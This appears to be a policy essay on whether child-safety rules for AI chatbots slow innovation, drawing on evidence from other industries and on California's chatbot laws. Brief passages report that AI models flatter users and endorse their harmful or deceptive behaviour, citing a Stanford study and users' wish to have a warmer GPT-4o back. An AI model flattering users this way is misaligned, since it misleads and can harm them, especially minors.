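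In early December Character.AI announced the result of its auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed three weeks earlier, bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the larger bid was in cash. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

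In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to block the sale because the buyer would receive sensitive records of minors' chats. The court still has to approve the deal. Character.AI collected those records when it admitted children based only on a typed date of birth, so its weak age checks are still causing it trouble long after it replaced them.

### Do customers reward safety?

Delay and age limits would cost companies less if customers preferred companies that accepted them. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. But the poll didn't measure whether they would give anything up for slower development. A parent who wants the industry to slow down may still use the most capable chatbot at work and let a child use the free version at home.

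When a company removes a chatbot feature that worries child-safety experts, customers may demand it back. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as less inclined to flatter when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. These users were not knowingly choosing danger, and some simply preferred the way GPT-4o wrote.

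The parents who had campaigned for protection gave Character.AI little credit for its ban. Garcia called its plan for checking ages "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Her objection is reasonable, because parents can't easily check such a safeguard themselves.

Business customers are in a better position to insist on safety, as the economic models suggest. Anthropic's success is consistent with this but does not confirm it. The company presents itself as a cautious developer, sells mainly to businesses and requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or older, and it competes with OpenAI for the lead. But many of its customers buy Claude to write software, and they may choose it because it writes good code, with its reputation for safety adding little or nothing. To know whether safety affected their choice, one would need to see customers choose between models that were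 equally capable and cost the same but differed in how thoroughly their makers had tested them.

A company can exclude children and still prosper, as Anthropic has. Its age limit costs it little revenue, because a ban on children doesn't deter an employer who pays for hundreds of programmers to use its products. The same ban would remove part of the core audience of a companion app whose typical user is between 13 and 25. Companies whose products children use most are therefore likely to lose the most from an age limit.

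## Evidence from other industries on speed, quality and rules protecting children

In other industries, researchers have compared thousands of similar products made under different levels of competition, or studied a market before and after a new rule. How far their results apply to chatbots depends on who chooses the product, who can judge its quality and who is harmed by its faults.

### Scientists racing to publish

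Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes first gets more of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures to compare the quality of 20,434 structures.

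The researchers first predicted how often other scientists would cite work on each protein, using facts available before a project began, such as the protein's species and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of this prediction) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on promising proteins. Scientists finished work on these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

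Adjusting for the size and complexity of proteins reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups have less reason to race, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. The quality of their structures also fell as a protein's promise rose, but less steeply than for other scientists. Subtracting the groups' decline from that of other scientists leaves about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.

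This comes much closer than anything in the AI industry to comparing the same work done with and without rivals. The comparison is imperfect because the genomics groups also differ from other laboratories in their funding and goals, and tend to work on simpler proteins.

Structures that were actually in a race differed in quality from the rest by only 0.018 standard deviations, which seems to count against the claim about competition. Hill and Stein explain that scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of the pressure. They therefore used an indirect measure of the threat, whether the protein came from humans. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their quality was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. Taken literally, this implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower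 quality by seven standard deviations. I find that hard to believe, and suspect that human proteins differ in other ways too. But Hill and Stein's explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to a chatbot company that hurries because of a rumour about Google.

Hill and Stein also asked scientists in several fields to imagine a project, and randomly varied how much competition the description suggested. Those who read about more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This finding is directly relevant to testing, although it reflects what the scientists expected to do rather than what they did.

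A prize doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. An earlier study of the same field, Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that winners get more attention but don't take everything, and that teams who lose a race are only 2.6% less likely to publish. Several chatbots share their market in much the same way.

Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again, but it would have been cheaper for the first team to take more care. The repairs usually required a new experiment, at about $120,000 for a typical structure, and Hill and Stein estimate that they have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971.

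### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can rush a safety decision even when there is no rival, and this effect can be studied in US drug approvals. Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing new drugs. Congress then gave it extra money from fees on drug companies in return for meeting deadlines, which are now six months for the most urgently needed drugs and ten months for most others. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

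In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that drug approvals piled up just before review deadlines. Drugs approved at the last minute were later more likely to leave the market or to need severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials under pressure neglect the final stage of a review, when they decide what the label should say and how to manage the drug's risks.

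Carpenter had published a similar finding in 2008, and the FDA replied that his data contained mistakes. He admitted this but said the agency's own records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In his corrected figures, reported in Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few corrections to the data could change the result noticeably.

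The 2012 study met the same objection. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other factors that might explain the safety problems. The link with deadlines was then neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had something to defend, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA and the disputed finding was Carpenter's own. Because they disagree about the data, I would treat the effect as possible but unproven.

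Even a firm result would be easy to misread. The study is about hurried final decisions, not short reviews, since a drug that the FDA approves the day before its deadline has had a longer review than one it approves after half the time. Difficult drugs probably take longest, and they may be riskier however carefully officials examine them. The study is relevant to GPT-4o, whose testers had to fit their work around a launch date. It is more relevant to any law that would give a government agency a fixed number of days to review a chatbot, because the FDA is also a government agency and, unlike OpenAI, has nothing to sell.

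### When rivals raise quality

Competition has opposite effects on quality in two well-studied services, English hospitals and American vehicle inspections. In 2006 the English health service began letting patients choose their hospital, while the government fixed the prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with more and fewer potential competitors nearby. Patients became less likely to die where hospitals had more potential competitors, and their treatment cost no more.

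In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and garages that failed a car were more likely to lose the customer if other garages were nearby. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver uses.

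The effect of competition on quality depends on what customers want. Hospitals compete by improving care because patients want to survive, while garages compete by making inspections more lenient because drivers want to pass. A teenager who likes a flattering chatbot is more like the driver, except that the teenager also suffers the harm, while a school buying a tutoring program is more like the patient.

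Product recalls are a poor measure of quality for extending this comparison to manufactured goods, because in many cases the manufacturer decides whether to announce one. If recalls rise when competition increases, products may have become worse, or companies may have become quicker to admit faults for fear of losing customers.

### Children's videos after YouTube's settlement

The best measurements of the drawbacks of a rule protecting children online come from YouTube. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars American online services aimed at children under 13 from collecting personal information without a parent's consent. In September 2019 YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that YouTube had broken this law. In January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements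 with videos made for children and switched off features such as comments, playlists and notifications to subscribers for them.

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared channels for children with channels for general audiences, to which the new restrictions did not apply. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports these changes for children's channels relative to the others:

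| What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Amount of content produced | −18% |
| Share of content that was original | −9% |
| Captions written by hand | −28% |
| Viewers' ratings | −9% |
| Views | −20% |

The likely reason is that advertisements earn less without personalization. Some creators who had tried turning it off saw the price of their advertisements fall by 60% to 90%. Channels that had made videos for both children and adults cut the share made for children by 36%. Smaller channels cut their output more than large ones, and the most popular quarter of channels had no significant loss of views.

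The comparison has two weaknesses. Nearly all the months after the change fell during the Covid pandemic, which may have affected children's viewing differently from adults'. Some children may also have moved to general channels, which would raise the views of the comparison group and make the loss look larger. The finding about output has some independent support. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries that found a similar fall in the supply of videos.

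It is also unclear how much of the loss the law caused. Collins writes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that some of what YouTube agreed to do goes beyond the law's requirements. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, argued that Google chose a way of complying that put the burden on independent creators. YouTube removed personalized advertising and the other features on the same day, so Johnson and colleagues can't tell how much damage each change did. A rule that restricted only advertising might have done much less damage, or only slightly less.

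This study did not measure whether children were better off. They had more privacy and fewer new videos, and the fall in views was a loss to them only if the videos were worth watching. For chatbots, the closest parallel is a rule that stops companies from making money from children in a particular way, such as through advertising or features that prolong conversations. Companies would then have less reason to make products for children, including good ones. Testing rules differ because a product that passes can still earn as much as before.

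### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union in May 2018, protects adults as well as children. It matters here because industry groups often cite its effect on small developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%.

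The disappearances are weak evidence against the law. Kollnig and Binns (2022) pointed out in *Response* that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. More than a month before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day, which looks much more like Google removing apps than developers choosing to leave. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

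Janßen and colleagues found that 30% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, left within a quarter, compared with 16% of other apps. They take this as a sign that the privacy law caused the departures. But Google was also acting against apps that collected personal data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's clean-up, because it also happened in Apple's store, where the number of new apps per quarter had halved by late 2018. A slowdown in the whole app market might explain it, and there is no unaffected region to compare with. Developers in the European Union withdrew 42% of their apps in the year after the law began, while developers in six countries outside the EU withdrew between 38% and 50%. Janßen and colleagues believe the law affected developers everywhere,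 but something else may have caused the changes.

Their survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers may understate the effect, because developers who had gone out of business could not take part.

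Janßen and colleagues also found that the apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of use. The apps that never appeared may be a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of all attempts also prevents many successes.

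From this they estimate that the law will eventually reduce the value of apps to consumers by about a third. If apps can replace one another much more easily than Janßen and colleagues estimated, the loss is about 13%. The calculation also leaves out privacy, which improved a little. About half of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission before the law, and 44% did afterwards, though part of that decline had begun earlier.

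### Britain's design code for children

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code is closer to the rules people now propose for chatbots, because it covers how companies design products that children are likely to use. Under the code, companies should set privacy high by default, turn off location tracking and avoid features that push children into giving up data. The data protection regulator began enforcing it in September 2021.

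In the months before that, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending late-evening notifications to younger teenagers, and Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private. *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 changes for children that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021.

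The timing suggests that the code had an effect, and the companies kept offering their products to British teenagers. But Wood counted announcements, and a company can announce a safeguard that barely works, as the tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts showed. The four companies were also under pressure from American politicians and European regulators then. Wood is a former deputy head of the British regulator, and the research centre that published his report is a partnership with 5Rights, the charity that campaigned for the code.

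Counting changes at four of the world's largest technology companies can't show what the code cost a start-up. The British evidence is strongest on what companies changed, while the studies of YouTube and apps are strongest on what people lost. Neither measures harm to children before and after the rule.

### Safer cars, lighters and toys

Researchers can count the injuries that physical products cause. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration took vehicles apart and priced their safety equipment to estimate how much its standards had added to the cost of a car. It estimated that the standards added $839, in 2002 prices, and 125 pounds to an average car of model year 2001. Kahane (2004), in *Lives Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, estimated that seat belts, airbags and other safety technologies saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002.

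That total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any rule required it, so the standards don't account for all of it. The agency was also evaluating its own work. Still, the estimate comes from comparing deaths in cars with and without each device, which is much better evidence than an announcement. Carmakers continued to develop new cars.

The American rule on cigarette lighters is a better comparison for children. Since 1994 it has required lighters to be difficult for children under five to operate. Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) compared fires started by children under five with fires started by older children, whom the design was not meant to stop. They estimated that the standard cut fires started by the younger group by 58% and prevented about 100 deaths in 1998.

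A laboratory can give a group of four-year-olds a lighter with the flame disabled and count how many can work it. Chatbot testers have no comparable trial for emotional dependence, and a company can change a chatbot the day after it passes a test. But the lighter study does suggest that researchers could evaluate a chatbot rule with an age limit by comparing teenagers just below the limit with those just above it, if the age checks work.

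### Fixed costs and small companies

A safety test that a large toy company can easily afford can ruin a small one. After a series of recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress passed a law in 2008 that required independent laboratories to test children's products. A large manufacturer could spread the fee over a million toys, while a carpenter who made fifty wooden trains had to pay for much the same tests. In 2011 Congress relieved very small manufacturers of some of the outside testing. They still had to meet the safety standards and get outside tests for some of the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts.

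The arithmetic for chatbots is similar. If an outside child-safety test costs $200,000, a company with 20 million users pays one cent per user, and a company with 20,000 users pays $10. The German app developers' complaints fit this pattern, since 85% of them mentioned administrative burdens and many had paid for legal advice or a data protection officer. Small YouTube channels, by contrast, lost advertising income and some of the features that helped viewers return to them, and an exemption from paperwork would not have restored either.

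Exempting small companies from safety tests is riskier for chatbots than for wooden trains. The number of children a carpenter's toys can hurt is limited by how many customers he has, but a chatbot can gain millions of users within months of its launch. Character.AI was a start-up when it released the kind of product that Google had held back. An exemption based on the number of users would have to end quickly as a service grew. Using public money to fund small developers' tests might be a safer way to help them than exempting them.

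### Can a rule prompt innovation?

Companies sometimes respond to a rule by innovating. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that pollution is often wasted material, and that a rule makes managers look for waste they had overlooked. The savings may cover part of the cost of complying, or even exceed it. This idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, applies only to well-designed rules, which set a goal and leave companies free to choose how to reach it.

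Many economists doubted that environmental rules could leave companies better off, because a company that could save money so easily should have done so without a rule. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, therefore separated this claim from the much weaker one that rules prompt some innovation. They found that American manufacturing industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but found little sign that these industries obtained more patents.

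Later reviews mostly keep that distinction. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) found fairly strong evidence that rules lead to some innovation, but mixed evidence that they make companies more competitive. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined the results of 103 studies and found both positive and negative effects. Benefits were more likely for whole regions or countries than for individual companies, which is consistent with rules helping some companies at the expense of others.

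For chatbots, the useful part of the hypothesis is its advice on how to design rules. Requiring a helpline message after certain phrases gives a company no reason to invent anything better, whereas a limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous replies in long conversations with a simulated teenager would reward whoever finds the cheapest way to meet it. But when a teenager becomes less dependent on its product, a company gains nothing comparable to recovered waste and may lose revenue. I therefore expect such a limit to produce better safeguards but not to pay for itself.

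Carmakers and makers of cigarette lighters could meet their standards through engineering and keep selling to the same customers. Creators of children's videos could not engineer a way to restore personalized advertising, so many made fewer videos or switched to making them for adults. A chatbot rule could have either effect. If it requires safer replies, companies can work on making them safer. But if it makes young users unprofitable, the cheapest response is to stop serving them, and children may lose good tutoring programs as well as harmful companion chatbots.

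## Laws on children and chatbots, and what followed from them

California has passed two main laws on companion chatbots since October 2025. Opponents predicted that such laws would burden companies with conflicting rules, endanger users' privacy and cut children off from useful tools. Only some of these predictions can be checked so far, because the first law requires little and most of the second doesn't apply until July 2027.

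Legislators have considered four kinds of rule, which affect innovation differently:

| Kind of rule | Example | Likely effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No toys that contain a companion chatbot | Removes good products along with bad ones |
| Age check | Estimating the age of every user | Inconveniences adults, and may lead companies to exclude minors |
| Design duty | A daily time limit for minors | Keeps the product available but changes what it does |
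| Testing duty | A risk assessment before release | Delays the product, and changes it only if the company acts on the results |

### One law and one veto

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law requires every operator of a companion chatbot to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

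SB 243 imposes design duties but requires no safety test before release. It also requires no age check, so a company that doesn't know its users' ages has few duties towards minors. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed industry pressure, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. The article also cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the state's bills.

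In the same month Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit exchanges. In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, Newsom called such exchanges abhorrent but wrote that the state could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether".

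He had a point about the wording. A persistent tester can make almost any chatbot misbehave, so almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of it, and the only certain way to comply would have been to shut out minors. A duty to take reasonable measures against the same behaviour doesn't force developers to do that, and the legislature chose that wording a year later.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

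OpenAI and Common Sense Media had each proposed a ballot measure for Californians to vote on directly. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI would instead support a single measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). The measure would have required companies to publish their child-safety policies, offer alerts to parents and submit to independent audits. By supporting it, OpenAI accepted compulsory audits eight months before they became law.

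A coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations objected both to the measure and to putting it before voters instead of leaving the matter to the legislature. In California, legislators usually can't amend a measure that voters have passed unless the measure allows it, so a mistake in the text would have been hard to correct. The sponsors halted their campaign.

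SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, built on the abandoned measure. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. CalMatters, a non-profit news organization, reported that it was one of 13 bills on children's online safety he signed that day.

Both the risk assessments and the independent audits survived in the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces. The duties begin in stages:

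| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operators must determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments before release, most design duties, and limits on advertising and data use |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audit of chatbots already available |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits for companies with annual revenue under $500 million |

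Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in the special duties towards known minors. It repeals the duties in SB 243 without setting a later date for the repeal, so they will probably end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin. The general duty to have a suicide and self-harm procedure continues throughout.

### What the testing duties require

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of several harms to children, including physical harm and severe psychological harm. It must also summarize its test results, describe its methods and take measures that reasonably reduce any risk it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why.

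The operator carries out this assessment itself and needs no government approval. The law sets no pass mark or waiting period. The operator must publish a child-safety policy but not its test scores. OpenAI already runs under-18 evaluations on its models, so the assessment might add little delay.

An audit could take longer. After its first audit, a chatbot needs another every two years, and also before the release of any substantial modification that the operator's own assessment shows to be riskier for children. A result like Luna's lower score on emotional reliance might require an extra audit. An audit as long as SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra would take about half the usual time between OpenAI's releases.

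This is the testing duty most likely to delay an important product, but it also gives the operator a reason not to find an increase in risk. The audit concentrates on policies, internal controls and records of testing. An auditor could check all of these without posing as a vulnerable teenager to test the chatbot.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The maximum for a negligent violation would be $50 million if it affected 10,000 children, an amount OpenAI takes in within half a day, and $5 billion if it affected a million. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on how courts count affected children. Families can sue over harm from forbidden replies or missing safeguards, but the law gives them no right to sue over a missing risk assessment or audit.

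The exemption from audits until 2032 partly addresses a complaint by the American Innovators Network, which argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. But Character.AI would easily have qualified for it. Even if every month had matched its best, its annual revenue would have been about $64 million, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Character.AI, the company whose early history looks most like under-testing, would have had to assess its own risks, but no outsider would have had to check its work for years.

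### How the bill became milder

As of July 2026, the bill required annual audits, sent each report to the state's attorney general, and would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. Under the enacted law, the attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report only for cause, and researchers have no access to the data. Earlier versions of the bill collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators also removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors.

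The July version required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk. Under the final law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, an operator can choose between alerting a linked parent and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, although CalMatters reported that the law requires operators to alert parents when they detect such a threat. An operator must also try to notify a parent once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of conversations with the chatbot.

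Altman tried to speak with Newsom in the week before the final vote, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cites Politico. On 28 August legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Gizmodo found it unclear whether Altman had anything to do with the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week.

OpenAI (2026) sent Newsom a letter of support on the same day. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, endorsed audits and finding risks before release. OpenAI may have concluded that the duties would be a small burden, or a heavier one for its rivals. It had just announced a teen product with many of the required features. Whatever its reason, OpenAI, which makes the most popular chatbot, did not argue that these testing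 duties would stop it from innovating.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to word state safety rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. Adam's Law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, according to two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*.

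### A ban on chatbot toys

Newsom also signed SB 867, which bans until 1 January 2031 the making or selling of toys that contain companion chatbots, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). Children Now, a children's advocacy group, argued for the ban in *SB 867* (2026), partly by citing the death of Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI's app and not a toy. His death shows how badly such a chatbot can harm a child, but provides little evidence of how often toys cause harm.

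*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that the ban only postpones writing safety standards and that foreign companies will keep developing these toys while Californian companies can't. Foreign companies can't legally sell the toys in California either, but the ban on manufacturing puts local companies at a disadvantage in other markets. The ban may also prevent useful research, since a company has little reason to test a toy it can't sell.

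### Congress and competition with China

Congress has considered both bans and parental controls. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for chatbot users. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026.

In the same month, senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which relies more on parents and would let them set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a third approach, a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

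The House of Representatives passed its own package on children's online safety on 29 June, but the Senate's versions of some measures differed, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals covering addictive features and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

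Congress and the White House have also fought over whether federal policy should override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on such laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with his policy, and asked his advisers to draft a national standard that would not override state protections for children.

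Supporters of a national standard argue that dozens of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. This argument is strongest for rules on developing the most advanced models. A time limit for Californian teenagers doesn't prevent OpenAI from training a better model, and a Chinese company that offers a companion chatbot in California has to obey the same law. China is also regulating these products. In December 2025 its internet regulator proposed rules for human-like chatbots, including a special mode for minors and a requirement that a guardian consent before a minor uses one for emotional companionship.

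The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, ordering seven companies to provide information. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. Their answers could allow a comparison of testing at rival companies, which the evidence from former employees does not allow. The order didn't require any company to change a product. The California State Senate cited the inquiry in its case for the toy ban.

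### The case against the laws

Ambrose (2026) makes the fullest recent case against age checks, bans and time limits in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show the need for effective rules, but she objects that legislators are copying social media policies that restrict useful tools without addressing the particular dangers of chatbots.

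Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork of rules. Most bills never become law, so the number overstates the immediate problem. Some of the rules overlap. Eichen and Leong report that draft regulations in Colorado, which has its own chatbot law, would accept largely the same age-estimation methods as California. Adam's Law accepts a risk assessment or audit made for another law if it is similar enough. A company still has to pay lawyers to read every law, which is a larger burden for a start-up than for Google.

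The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has focused on privacy and access to information. It called the GUARD Act a surveillance mandate, because a company that must identify children has to check adults as well. Age checks do put personal data at risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had supplied in disputes over their age.

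California's method should reduce this risk for apps. Whoever sets up an account on the phone enters the user's age, and the operating system then sends the app only an age group, such as 13 to 15. People who use a chatbot in a web browser may have to prove their age another way. The proposed regulations allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

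Ambrose prefers a voluntary "child flag". A parent would set it once on a child's device, and apps would have to check it. The flag would not affect adults and would require no extra personal data. But it would not help children whose parents never set it, and those parents may also be the least likely to use other controls.

EFF also opposes rules that depend on parents' approval, an objection made in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). A teenager who wants private advice about violence at home could be worse off if the app notifies the violent parent. Adam's Law partly allows for this, since an operator doesn't have to alert a parent about a threat of self-harm if the alert would risk serious harm to the child.

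The time limits in Adam's Law illustrate the objection about lost tools. By default, a minor may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a linked parent can change these limits. They apply to algebra help as well as to romantic role-play. According to O'Leary, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT in a given week use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. That figure doesn't show how much they learn, but it suggests that a limit on total time will affect useful conversations as well as harmful ones.

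The law also requires memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, with more room for exceptions from age 16. OpenAI argues that memory helps ChatGPT detect worrying patterns and continue long school projects. But memory can strengthen a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. Limiting memory only in emotional conversations might preserve more of the benefits, though the operator would need to be able to recognize those conversations.

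### The case for the laws

Supporters of Adam's Law argue that companies released powerful chatbots to children without adequate protection and won't fix the problem voluntarily. Adam Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". Some supporters, including Children Now and the advocacy group Encode, wanted a stronger bill.

In a letter to several AI developers, 42 state attorneys general described flattering and delusional replies as "dark patterns", designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to block state laws on AI.

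The Assembly committee's analysis cites a study by Stanford computer scientists that supports the concern about flattery. AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single flattering exchange made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again. The study wasn't about children, but it is a reason to doubt Ambrose's advice that legislators should stop blaming flattery. If users prefer flattering AI, a company that is the only one to remove flattery may lose them to a competitor.

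### Rules in force abroad

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces industry codes that have covered companion chatbots since March 2026. The codes require services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and require riskier services to check users' ages. Fines can reach A$49.5 million. ChatGPT and its main rivals remain available in Australia.

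One company that provides programs for creating fake nude images did block Australian users in November 2025, before these codes took effect. It did so after a warning from eSafety, which said people had used the company's services to make sexual images of schoolchildren. It would be wrong to count this withdrawal as lost innovation, so the number of withdrawn products is a poor measure of how much innovation a rule prevents.

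On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored access after four weeks with a new screen asking users to confirm their age.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around blocks rose. The sudden ban therefore disrupted adults' work, at least briefly, over a problem that was partly about children. The age screen that replaced it was cheap, but a child could get past it by clicking a button.

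### What companies changed, and why

Several companies have restricted or redesigned their chatbots for minors since summer 2025. The table compares these changes with the lawsuits and laws of the time:

| Change | Legal pressure on the company | State of California law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines had sued in August | No companion chatbot law in force |
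| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Several families had sued | SB 243 signed but not yet in force |
| Meta withdraws AI characters from teenagers, January 2026 | New Mexico's trial was about to begin | SB 243 in force |
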